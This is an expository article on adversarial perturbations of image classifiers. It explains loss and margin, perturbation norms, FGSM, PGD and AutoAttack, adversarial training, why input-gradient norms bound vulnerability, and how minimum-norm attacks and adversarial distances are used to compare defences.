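# Input gradients, loss-surface smoothness and the local stability of classifiers under adversarial perturbation

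## Adversarial perturbations and what local stability means

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a classifier's input, chosen to make the classifier give a wrong answer. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where a person often cannot tell the altered picture from the original. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since found it in almost every kind of network they have tried. A classifier is locally stable at an input if no small change to that input changes its answer.

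Checking every small change to an input is impossible, so much research has looked for stability in the shape of the loss, which training minimizes. When the loss barely changes with the input, the classifier's answer stays the same in some cases but not all. Explaining the exceptions requires some definitions.

### Scores, loss and margin

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits, z_1 to z_K for K classes, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

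p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class y. The loss is close to zero when p_y is close to one, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so it is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong.

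Suppose a three-class network gives logits of 4, 2 and 1, and the first class is correct. The margin is 2, the correct class has probability 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. A perturbation then moves the logits to 2.5, 3 and 1. The margin is now −0.5, the prediction is wrong, and the loss has risen to 1.05.

Loss and margin usually move together, but the loss alone does not always show whether the answer is right. A loss below log 2, about 0.69, guarantees a correct answer, and a loss above log K guarantees a wrong one. Between those values the answer can be right or wrong; with ten classes, the range is 0.69 to 2.30. The loss also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all three original logits by ten changes none of the network's answers, but it reduces the loss from 0.17 to about two billionths.

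### How small is small

The nominal input x is the original input, and δ is the change added to it, so the classifier receives x + δ. Researchers measure the size of δ with one of three norms. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate.

The measured size of a perturbation depends heavily on the choice of norm. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Shifting every value by 0.03 gives a perturbation with an l-infinity norm of 0.03, an l2 norm of about 1.7 and an l1 norm of about 92. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 makes all three norms equal 1.

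Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which most code rescales to the range from 0 to 1. An l-infinity limit of 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10, therefore lets an attacker move every colour value up or down by as much as 8 levels, independently of the others. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than 1/255 of the range, because 8-bit images discard all information below that level. A limit of 8/255 is well beyond the scope of that argument and rests on the looser idea that a person would still see the same picture.

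Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) quantify local stability in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*. A network is robust at x to perturbations of size ε if the highest-scoring class is the same at x and x + δ for every δ with norm at most ε. This definition does not require that class to be correct, so a network can be robust at an input it misclassifies.

The usual test scores, clean and robust accuracy, take correctness into account. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may perturb each input by up to a fixed size. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% under perturbations of up to 8/255. The top-ranked model has 93.68% and 73.71%, respectively.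 Most defended models do worse on both measures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports averages of 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy across 98 of them.

### Two attacks

Finding the worst perturbation exactly is NP-hard, so in practice robust accuracy means accuracy under some particular attack. The simplest one in wide use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, which takes a single step:

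1. Compute the input gradient at the nominal input, that is, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each input coordinate.
2. Keep only the sign of each derivative.
3. Move every coordinate by ε in the direction of its sign, then clip the result to the valid pixel range.

For logistic regression, the fast gradient sign method gives the most damaging perturbation within the l-infinity limit. For a deep network, it does so only to the extent that the loss is linear over the whole neighbourhood. Even so, with an ε of 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of perturbed handwritten digits.

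Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, in this form:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the nominal input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every coordinate by a small step in the direction of its sign.
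3. Pull back to the limit any coordinate that is now more than ε from its nominal value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In an l2 attack, step 2 follows the gradient itself and step 3 shrinks δ to length ε.

Measured robust accuracy depends strongly on the attack. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained to resist perturbations of 8/255, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Any such measurement is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss adversarial perturbations that exist.

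### AutoAttack

PGD also has settings, and a badly set attack makes a weak defence look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to two causes, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when the network is very confident. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune, and an input counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

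- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It begins with steps of size 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD-DLR works the same way on a ratio of logit differences, which does not change when someone rescales the logits. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a different class.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 of them, and watches the scores.

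Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but two, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Since AutoAttack needs no tuning, results from different groups are comparable, and RobustBench bases its ranking on it. Some papers run a reduced version, however. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, left out the FAB attack and used a quarter of the test images and 40 steps instead of 100, which put its accuracies about 0.5% above the leaderboard's.

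Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and that is the right way to read its results. Some defences add dummy classes to the network to absorb perturbed inputs. For one such defence, *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) reports robust accuracy of 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under an attack designed for that type of defence.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

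Attacks are also the raw material of the main defence. Adversarial training means training on inputs perturbed, at each step, to raise the current network's loss. Goodfellow and his co-authors had already trained on an even mix of the ordinary loss and the loss at FGSM examples. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, gave the practice a general form by treating it as robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that looks for solutions which stay good under the worst error the data might contain. Their objective is

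min over θ of Σ_i [ max over x̃_i in U_i of J(θ, x̃_i, y_i) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, J for the loss, and U_i for the set of allowed versions of the i-th training input, for instance everything within 8/255 of it. The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on what the attack produces. They described the aim as increasing the "local stability" of the network, and reported that new adversarial examples became harder to generate.

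The inner maximum cannot be computed exactly, so Shaham and his co-authors alternated one gradient step on the input to raise the loss with one on the weights to lower it. This takes about twice the computation of ordinary training. With an l-infinity limit on the perturbation, the input step is FGSM. With an l1 limit, it changes only the coordinate, or the few coordinates, where the gradient is largest.

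Mądry and colleagues kept the min-max form and used several steps of PGD for the inner problem. The loss could have many local maxima within the allowed set, and if PGD stopped at low ones, training might protect the network only against weak perturbations. To test this, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient methods will not find perturbations with much higher loss. They acknowledged that it does not rule out isolated higher peaks.

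### Two surfaces, one word

The loss depends on both the input and the weights, and researchers use "flat" to describe how it changes with either. Here, unless stated otherwise, "loss surface" means the loss as a function of the input, with the weights held fixed.

A classifier with one input and one weight can have a loss that is steep in the input but almost flat in the weight. Suppose its score is w·x and a positive score is correct, with w = 100 and x = 0.02, so that the score is 2. Lowering the input by 0.03 reduces the score to −1, which is wrong, while lowering the weight by 0.03 reduces it only to 1.9994.

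Much of that contrast comes from the units, though. The change to the input was 150% of its value, and a 150% cut in the weight would also have brought the score to −1. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) extends this equivalence from linear models to deep networks. It proves that flatness over the weights of the penultimate layer limits how far the loss can rise close to an input. In the paper's experiments, the neighbourhood where this limit holds was too small to stop the classifier's answer from changing.

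In real networks, the loss surface can be flat over the weights but sharp over the input. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 twice, once in the ordinary way and once adversarially. Both networks reached about 90% clean accuracy. Under attack at 8/255, the ordinary network scored 0.0% and the adversarially trained one 44.71%. Plotted over the weights, both loss surfaces were wide and flat, with no obvious difference. Plotted over the input, the ordinary network's surface had a narrow, sharp valley around the image, while the adversarially trained network's was much flatter. The plots show only two directions out of thousands, so they illustrate the difference more than they measure it.

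Even papers on adversarial training use "flat" in two senses. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021), flatness refers to the loss over the weights, while *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) uses "flatter" for the loss around an input.

### Slope, curvature and distance

Three quantities describe how stable a classifier is around a nominal input. The first, the slope, is the size of the input gradient at that point, measured in the dual of the attack's norm (l1 for l-infinity attacks and l2 for l2 attacks). Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, far less computation than the other two require.

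Curvature is how fast the input gradient changes as the input changes. It is measured by the eigenvalues of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, that matrix has more than nine million entries, so researchers usually estimate only its largest eigenvalues or use a substitute measure. Qin and colleagues use the local linearity measure, which is the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation at the nominal input, taken over a neighbourhood of that input.

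Adversarial distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer on a given input to a wrong one. It depends only on the classifier's answers, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it. Attacks can only give an upper bound, because a better search might find a smaller perturbation. Robust accuracy at a given ε is the share of test inputs whose adversarial distance exceeds ε, with inputs the network already misclassifies assigned a distance of zero. Robust accuracy at a single ε can mislead, because models may rank differently at another ε. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied ε from the leaderboard's standard value for l2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

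## Why a small input gradient limits the damage of a small perturbation

A small perturbation can raise the loss by at most roughly the size of the perturbation multiplied by the size of the input gradient, so the rise is small when the gradient is small. This estimate comes from a linear approximation to the loss and is only as accurate as that approximation.

### From a straight line to a dual norm

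Write L(x) for the loss at the nominal input x and g for the input gradient there. The first-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss near x by

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ = L(x) + g_1 δ_1 + … + g_d δ_d

where d is the number of input coordinates. The error shrinks faster than δ does, so for a small enough perturbation the term g·δ accounts for nearly all of the change in loss. An attacker with a size limit of ε therefore wants the δ that makes g·δ as large as possible.

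Under an l-infinity limit, each coordinate can move by up to ε independently of the others. The term g_i δ_i reaches its maximum, ε|g_i|, when δ_i has size ε and the same sign as g_i. The maximum of the sum is therefore ε(|g_1| + … + |g_d|), which is ε times the l1 norm of the gradient. The FGSM step reaches this maximum.

Under an l2 limit, g·δ is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the attacker's best δ points along the gradient and raises the loss by ε times the gradient's l2 norm. Under an l1 limit, the attacker has a total change of ε to divide among the coordinates. Each unit of change in coordinate i raises the loss by |g_i|, so the attacker puts all of it into the coordinate with the largest |g_i|.

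Here is how the three limits compare for an input with three coordinates, a gradient of (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and an ε of 0.1:

| Norm that limits the attack | Worst perturbation | Matching gradient norm | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | l1 = 1.0 | 0.100 |
| l2 | (0.088, −0.044, 0.015) | l2 = 0.68 | 0.068 |
| l1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | l-infinity = 0.6 | 0.060 |

The dual norm covers all of these cases. For any norm on perturbations, the dual norm of g, written ‖g‖\*, is the largest value of g·u over all vectors u of size at most 1. Stretching u to size ε gives the general rule:

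largest rise in loss ≈ ε ‖g‖\*

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2019) states this as a lemma. For an attack limited in the lp norm, the dual norm is the lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

### Adding up 3,072 small effects

Suppose the loss gradient at a CIFAR-10 image has size 0.01 in each of its 3,072 coordinates, some positive and some negative. Moving one colour value across its whole range, from 0 to 1, would change the predicted loss by only 0.01.

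An attacker with the usual l-infinity limit of 8/255 can change all 3,072 input values at once. The l1 norm of the gradient is 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.7, so the predicted rise in loss is 30.7 × 8/255, or about 0.96. A loss of 0.17 before the attack would rise to about 1.13, and a correct answer is guaranteed only when the loss is below 0.69.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the loss. If each coordinate moves up or down by 8/255, independently and with equal probability, each move raises or lowers the loss by about 0.0003137, and most of these changes cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.0003137 × √3,072, or about 0.017.

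The attack's effect is therefore about √3,072 ≈ 55 times the typical effect of noise. The sum of n equal effects grows in proportion to n when they all have the same sign, but its typical size grows only as √n when their signs are random. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, presents the sign calculation as the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents.

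By the same arithmetic, keeping the predicted rise below 0.1 at 8/255 requires the gradient's l1 norm to stay below 3.2, an average magnitude of about 0.001 per coordinate.

### Linear classifiers

The link between gradient and adversarial distance is exact for a linear classifier. It computes each logit as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, z_k = w_k·x + b_k, so the gradient of the logit is the weight vector w_k at every input.

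Take an input of class y that the classifier gets right, and suppose there is only one other class, k. A perturbation δ changes the margin z_y − z_k by (w_y − w_k)·δ. By the argument above, a perturbation of size ε can reduce the margin by at most ε‖w_y − w_k‖\*, and the best one does reduce it by that much. The two classes tie when the reduction equals the margin, so

adversarial distance = margin / ‖w_y − w_k‖\*

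With more than two classes, the attacker can compute this ratio for each wrong class, using the logit difference for that class in place of the margin. The smallest ratio is the adversarial distance. The class with the second-highest logit may not have the smallest ratio, since a class with a lower logit may have a larger weight difference.

For example, if the margin is 2 and the two weight vectors differ by 0.02 in each of 3,072 coordinates, the l1 norm of their difference is 61.4. The l-infinity distance to the decision boundary is then 2/61.4 = 0.033, or 8.3/255. The l2 norm of the difference is 1.11, so the l2 distance is 2/1.11 = 1.8.

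The formula is exact for the logits but not for the cross-entropy loss, which curves even when the logits are linear. In the two-class example, the loss is 0.13 at the nominal input and 0.69 at the tie, a rise of 0.57, but the loss gradient at the nominal input predicts a rise of only 0.24.

In a deep network, the gradients of the logits also vary with the input, so the formula becomes a lower bound. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues quote a version that Hein and Andriushchenko proved in 2017. It divides each logit difference by the largest dual norm of that difference's gradient in the neighbourhood of the input. No perturbation smaller than the smallest of these ratios can change the predicted class.

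### Growth with the number of inputs

An attack that adds up small effects across all coordinates might work better on larger images, depending on how the individual derivatives change as the number of coordinates, d, grows. Goodfellow and his co-authors used a linear model to predict that vulnerability would grow in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to √d, because the typical weight shrinks as a neuron receives more inputs.

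They illustrate the argument with a single neuron that takes a weighted sum of all d inputs, treating its output as the loss. Before training, the weights are normally drawn at random with variance 1/d, which keeps the size of the output steady for any number of inputs. A typical weight, and so a typical derivative, then has size 1/√d. The l1 norm of the gradient is about d × 1/√d = √d, so an l-infinity attack of size ε changes the output by about ε√d. The derivatives would have to shrink as 1/d for the damage to stay constant as d grows.

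The result is the same for other norms if the limit allows the same change per pixel. For an l2 attack, the gradient norm stays constant as d grows, but the l2 length of a perturbation with a fixed change per pixel grows as √d, so the product of the two again grows as √d.

For deep networks, the proof rests on five assumptions:

- A ReLU, which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero, follows every neuron after the input, and it blocks half of the values it receives, whatever the weights.
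- The neurons form layers, and no path through the network crosses a layer twice.
- Each weight has mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to its neuron.
- Weights in different layers are independent.
- Any two weights of the same neuron are uncorrelated.

He initialisation, the standard scheme for ReLU networks, satisfies the last three assumptions by design, and the assumption about blocking is usually a good approximation. The full result also requires every input to have the same pattern of connections to the output. Fully connected networks have this property, and convolutional networks have it except near the image border.

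Under these assumptions, the derivative of a logit with respect to one input is a sum over all unblocked paths from that input to the logit, where each path contributes the product of its weights. When the derivative is squared and averaged, the cross terms between different paths vanish, and each neuron on a path contributes a factor of 2/n × 1/2 = 1/n. With d inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, there are 100 paths from each input to a logit, and each contributes 1/d × 1/100, so the average squared derivative is 1/d. In a deeper or wider network, the number of paths grows by the same factor as their contributions shrink, so the average is still 1/d. The typical derivative is therefore 1/√d, as for the single neuron, and the loss gradient scales in the same way.

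The theorem does not cover residual networks, because their shortcut connections violate the variance assumption. Theory predicts smaller gradients for networks with average pooling, because layers that average neighbouring values have fixed weights that are smaller than random ones. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, these networks were harder to attack than others, but by less than the theory predicted.

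### Random networks and trained ones

The theorem concerns the first-order rise in loss, which does not guarantee that the predicted class changes. Later proofs established that it does change in random networks. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) covers fully connected networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most inputs to these networks, an adversarial example lies at an l2 distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. If the typical pixel value stays fixed, ‖x‖ grows as √d, so the l2 distance stays roughly constant while the change per pixel shrinks as 1/√d.

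Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a similar result for random convolutional networks with smooth activation functions and a fixed number of layers. Their classifier has two classes and decides by the sign of a single output. The core of the proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output at x is at most some constant a in absolute value.
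2. The l2 norm of the gradient at x is at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient norm therefore stays above 2C/3 throughout that neighbourhood. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. With some further work, they show that a single gradient step is enough. The argument requires the gradient to hardly change over the distance travelled, and a measurement at x alone cannot establish this. The experiments in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) are consistent with this argument, since both the l2 gradient norm and the smallest step that flipped the answer stayed about constant as the dimension grew.

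Training changes the weights, so none of these proofs applies to a finished classifier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore tested the square-root rule on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per edge by copying neighbouring pixels. For each size, they trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at several strengths of PGD training, spacing out the filters to cover similar parts of the picture. They then attacked the networks with perturbations of 0.08% of the pixel range.

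After ordinary training, the average l1 gradient norm on test images still grew in proportion to √d, and so did vulnerability. Going from 32 to 256 pixels per edge multiplies d by 64, so √d scaling implies an eightfold increase in the gradient norm. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size. Stronger PGD training weakened the dependence on dimension and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

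Copied pixels add no information, so this is good evidence that the networks, not the images, cause the gradient norm to grow with image size. A network that first averaged the copies would have the same l1 gradient norm at every size. Ordinary training did not find a solution like this that held on new images. Gradient norms on the training images fell during training until they no longer depended on image size, but on the test images they rose.

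Real high-resolution images show a similar trend. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on three image collections at 64 to 400 pixels per edge. They measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As the resolution rose from 64 to 400, this figure for the most robust network at each size fell about 6-fold on food photographs and more than 20-fold on AI-generated images.

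If margins stayed the same, the square-root rule would predict a 39-fold fall in the squared change. Some individual networks showed a larger fall and others a smaller one. For an undefended ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, the fall was about 8-fold on the food photographs and about 130-fold on the AI-generated images. The direction of the effect is consistent, but √d predicts its size poorly in any one case. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the network architecture is responsible.

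### Gradient norm and measured vulnerability

Whether gradient norms predict vulnerability across different kinds of training is a separate matter, and it is the subject of the main experiment by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. They trained many CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, six convolutional layers and one linear layer. The training methods were:

- penalties on the l1 or l2 norm of the input gradient
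- training on a mix of clean images and one-step adversarial examples, with l-infinity or l2 limits
- PGD training with seven steps
- a penalty on differences between the gradients of different logits

They varied the strength of each method and measured each network's average input-gradient norm and its vulnerability, defined as the share of inputs on which a PGD attack of 0.5% of the pixel range changed the network's answer.

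The two measurements, plotted against each other, fell close to the same curve for all of the training methods. Knowing the training method added almost nothing to a prediction based on the average gradient norm. The l1 and l2 norms of the gradient were almost exactly proportional across networks, so plotting either one gave much the same result. Gradient penalties and training on adversarial examples also gave closely matching results, as expected from a first-order argument for small perturbations.

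Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the measurement on ten networks trained with the l1 penalty, using one-step attacks, iterative l2 attacks and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The measured vulnerability varied considerably between attacks, but for each attack it rose almost linearly with the gradient norm.

The relation also appeared during training. On the 256-pixel images, the test loss of weakly regularised networks began to rise after about 50 passes through the data, although their test error kept falling slightly until the end. Their gradient norms rose with the loss, and the networks became considerably easier to attack.

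The theory doesn't require agreement this close, because adversarial distance depends on the margin as well as the gradient, as the linear case shows. The average gradient norm can determine vulnerability alone only if margins are similar across the networks or vary with the gradients. That is plausible for networks with one architecture and one dataset, but it may not hold for a more varied group. The relation is also between averages, so it doesn't show that the gradient at a particular image predicts how easy that image is to attack.

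The networks were small even for 2019, and the attack was weak. Its limit of 0.5% of the pixel range is 1.275/255, less than a sixth of the usual 8/255. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) partly address these limitations in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They tested larger networks, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at 8/255. Adversarial training lowered the average l1 gradient norm of both networks, and even a small training perturbation lowered it significantly with little loss of clean accuracy. Their main comparison varies only the strength of adversarial training, so it does not show whether the gradient norm still predicts vulnerability at 8/255 when the training methods differ.

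Even 1.275 levels may be too far for the straight-line approximation to be accurate. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues tested seven modern image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, in *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026). Along random directions, the typical response was already more than 10% off the straight-line prediction at less than a third of one brightness level.

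## Comparing training methods by the distance to the nearest adversarial example

Unlike the gradient norm, the adversarial distance measures stability directly, whatever the shape of the loss, so it suits comparisons between training methods that change the loss surface in different ways. However, nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, and the choice of average can determine which method ranks higher.

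### One input and a whole test set

In symbols, the adversarial distance of an input x with correct class y is

D(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the classifier's answer at x + δ is not y

where x + δ has to stay within the valid pixel range. A misclassified input has a distance of zero.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) summarizes the distances over a test set by dividing each l2 distance by the l2 norm of the image and averaging the results. The average was 0.2 for a small convolutional network for handwritten digits and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, a much larger network for photographs. A change of about one five-hundredth of the image's norm was therefore enough, on average, to fool GoogLeNet.

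### Why a measured distance is an upper bound

An attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the exact distance is hard to compute. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) shows how to turn a logical formula into a ReLU network for which finding an adversarial example amounts to finding values that make the formula true. Deciding whether an adversarial example exists within ε is therefore NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, and an exact solver can still handle small networks.

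Marro and Lombardi used such a solver to check how much ordinary attacks overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. They trained networks of about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters on MNIST handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and computed exact l-infinity distances for more than 2,000 images from each dataset. The smallest perturbation found by any of seven simpler methods, one of which was random noise, was about 4% larger than the exact distance on MNIST and 2% larger on CIFAR-10. The exact computation took about 45,000 core-hours, while a faster version of the seven methods took eight hours on a desktop machine and did about as well.

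This is encouraging, but the networks were tiny by current standards, and the ordinarily trained ones classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. The comparison also leaves out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases for which the solver failed to reach a proven minimum, and attacks may do worst in those cases.

Searching in random directions can greatly overstate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. In the plots by Yu and colleagues, the decision boundary was far from the image along a random direction, but within a single brightness level along the directions used in the attacks.

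### How minimum-norm attacks search

Most attacks introduced so far search for an error within a fixed limit ε on the perturbation's size. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Many minimum-norm attacks rely on the formula for linear classifiers, in which the distance to the boundary with another class is the logit difference divided by the dual norm of its gradient.

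DeepFool applies this formula repeatedly. Its l2 version works as follows:

1. At the current point, compute all logits and their gradients.
2. For each other class, divide the logit difference by the l2 norm of the difference between the two gradients, and choose the class with the smallest ratio.
3. Move straight to the place where the linear approximation puts the boundary with that class.
4. Repeat until the answer changes. The final perturbation is the sum of all the steps, lengthened by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary.

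The search ends at the first crossing, so the perturbation it finds is not guaranteed to be the shortest. Even so, the fast gradient sign method's perturbations were on average about five times as long on CIFAR-10 and more than ten times as long on ImageNet. Part of that gap arises because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured length in l2, whereas the sign method is designed for l-infinity, and because they gave the sign method one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

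The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the margin. If the margin has too little weight, the classifier's answer doesn't change, and if it has too much, the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attack is slow because it runs several times for each image to find the right weight by binary search.

FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, approximates the decision boundary as flat near the current point and moves along it towards the original image.

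*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) combines projected gradient descent with a limit on the perturbation's size, ε, that changes at every step. Until the attack finds an adversarial example, it sets ε to the current size of the perturbation plus the distance to the boundary that the linear formula predicts. Afterwards, it shrinks ε by a small percentage when the current point is adversarial and enlarges it when the point is not. Between these adjustments, it takes a gradient step that lowers the margin, then pulls the result back to within ε of the original input. The point moves back and forth across the boundary, and the adjustments become smaller until it settles. The result is a local minimum, so a different starting point can lead to a closer adversarial example.

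### Which attacks come closest

Papers that introduce a new attack usually report that it beats older ones. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on the same models, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For attacks that need a fixed ε, it searched for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded. Each attack's score measures how close its distances come to the smallest found by any of the attacks, and is 100% if it matches them on every image.

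For l2 distances on CIFAR-10, the best score was 92.9%, reached by both DDN, an l2-only forerunner of Pintor and colleagues' method, and APGD, the form of projected gradient descent in AutoAttack. For l-infinity distances, the version of APGD that targets several wrong classes in turn scored highest, at 97.6%. DeepFool was among the worst, with one widely used implementation scoring 40.6% in l2 and 46.8% in l-infinity.

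The scores also depended on the software. For l1 distances, APGD's original code scored 90.9%, while the version in another library scored about 26%. By default, that version restarted from five random points, and it used up its allowed passes before it could try smaller perturbations.

None of the attacks scored 100%, so a combination should do better than any one of them. Scionis and colleagues built combinations of minimum-norm attacks using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes per image, their l2 combination came at least as close to the smallest known distances as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models, and their l-infinity combination did so on 10. At the standard limits for robust accuracy, the l2 combination gave accuracies 1.5 points lower on average than AutoAttack's, but in l-infinity AutoAttack's were 0.2 points lower. A combination of this kind is therefore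 the best current choice for l2 distances, while for l-infinity the two methods differ little. All the attacks in these combinations use gradients, so they can overstate the distance for a model that masks its gradients.

### From distances to robust accuracy

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose distance to the nearest adversarial example exceeds ε. The distances for a set of inputs therefore give robust accuracy at every ε, as a curve that starts at the clean accuracy and falls to zero at the largest distance.

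The median distance is the ε at which the same curve falls to 50% robust accuracy, and the mean distance is the area under the curve. Each of the n inputs adds 1/n to the curve's height from zero up to its own distance D(x), which contributes an area of D(x)/n, and these areas add up to the mean.

Here are two models tested on four inputs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial distances | 0, 1, 1, 10 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
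| Mean distance | 3 | 2 |
| Median distance | 1 | 2 |
| Clean accuracy | 75% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 1.5 | 25% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 5 | 25% | 0% |

Model A has the higher mean distance, and model B has the higher median. Robust accuracy is higher for B at a perturbation size of 1.5 and for A at 5. A's mean is higher only because of its last input. If that input's distance were 5 instead of 10, A's mean would be 1.75, which is lower than B's. If attackers can realistically make changes of up to 1.5, B is the better model, and A's extra distance on its last input gives no added protection.

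Curves of robust accuracy against perturbation size also cross in practice. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained two CIFAR-10 networks, one with an l-infinity limit of 2/255 and the other with a limit of 8/255. Each network had the higher robust accuracy at the limit used in its own training. Under attacks of up to 2/255, the network trained at 2/255 scored 83.2% against 77.1%, while at 8/255 the network trained at 8/255 scored 54.0% against 46.1%.

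Scionis and colleagues propose a ranking that needs no choice of ε. They divide the area under a model's curve by the area for an imaginary model that has, on every input, the largest distance of any model in the comparison. Because the area equals the mean distance, this ranks models by their mean distance. In the example above, the imaginary model has distances of 2, 2, 2 and 10, so A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.5. Inputs with very large distances can still dominate the result.

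### Rules for a fair comparison

Distances can be compared only when they are measured in the same norm, and readers also need to know which norm each model was trained for. Among the 20 CIFAR-10 defences that Scionis and colleagues ranked, the best in l-infinity was trained for that norm and came 16th in l2. A model trained for l1 came third in l2 and 16th in l-infinity.

Misclassified inputs need the same treatment for every model. Leaving out the input that model A gets wrong raises its mean from 3 to 4, though the classifier is the same. Leaving out misclassified inputs can also reward errors, because inputs that a model only just gets right tend to have short distances, which drop out of the mean if the model gets those inputs wrong instead. Pintor and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning misclassified inputs a distance of zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure the distance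 to any change of answer, so their definition gives misclassified inputs a positive distance.

Failed attacks cause a similar problem. Pintor and colleagues record them as infinite distances, which leave the median finite if there are few of them but make the mean infinite. Dropping the failures would remove the inputs on which the model may be most stable.

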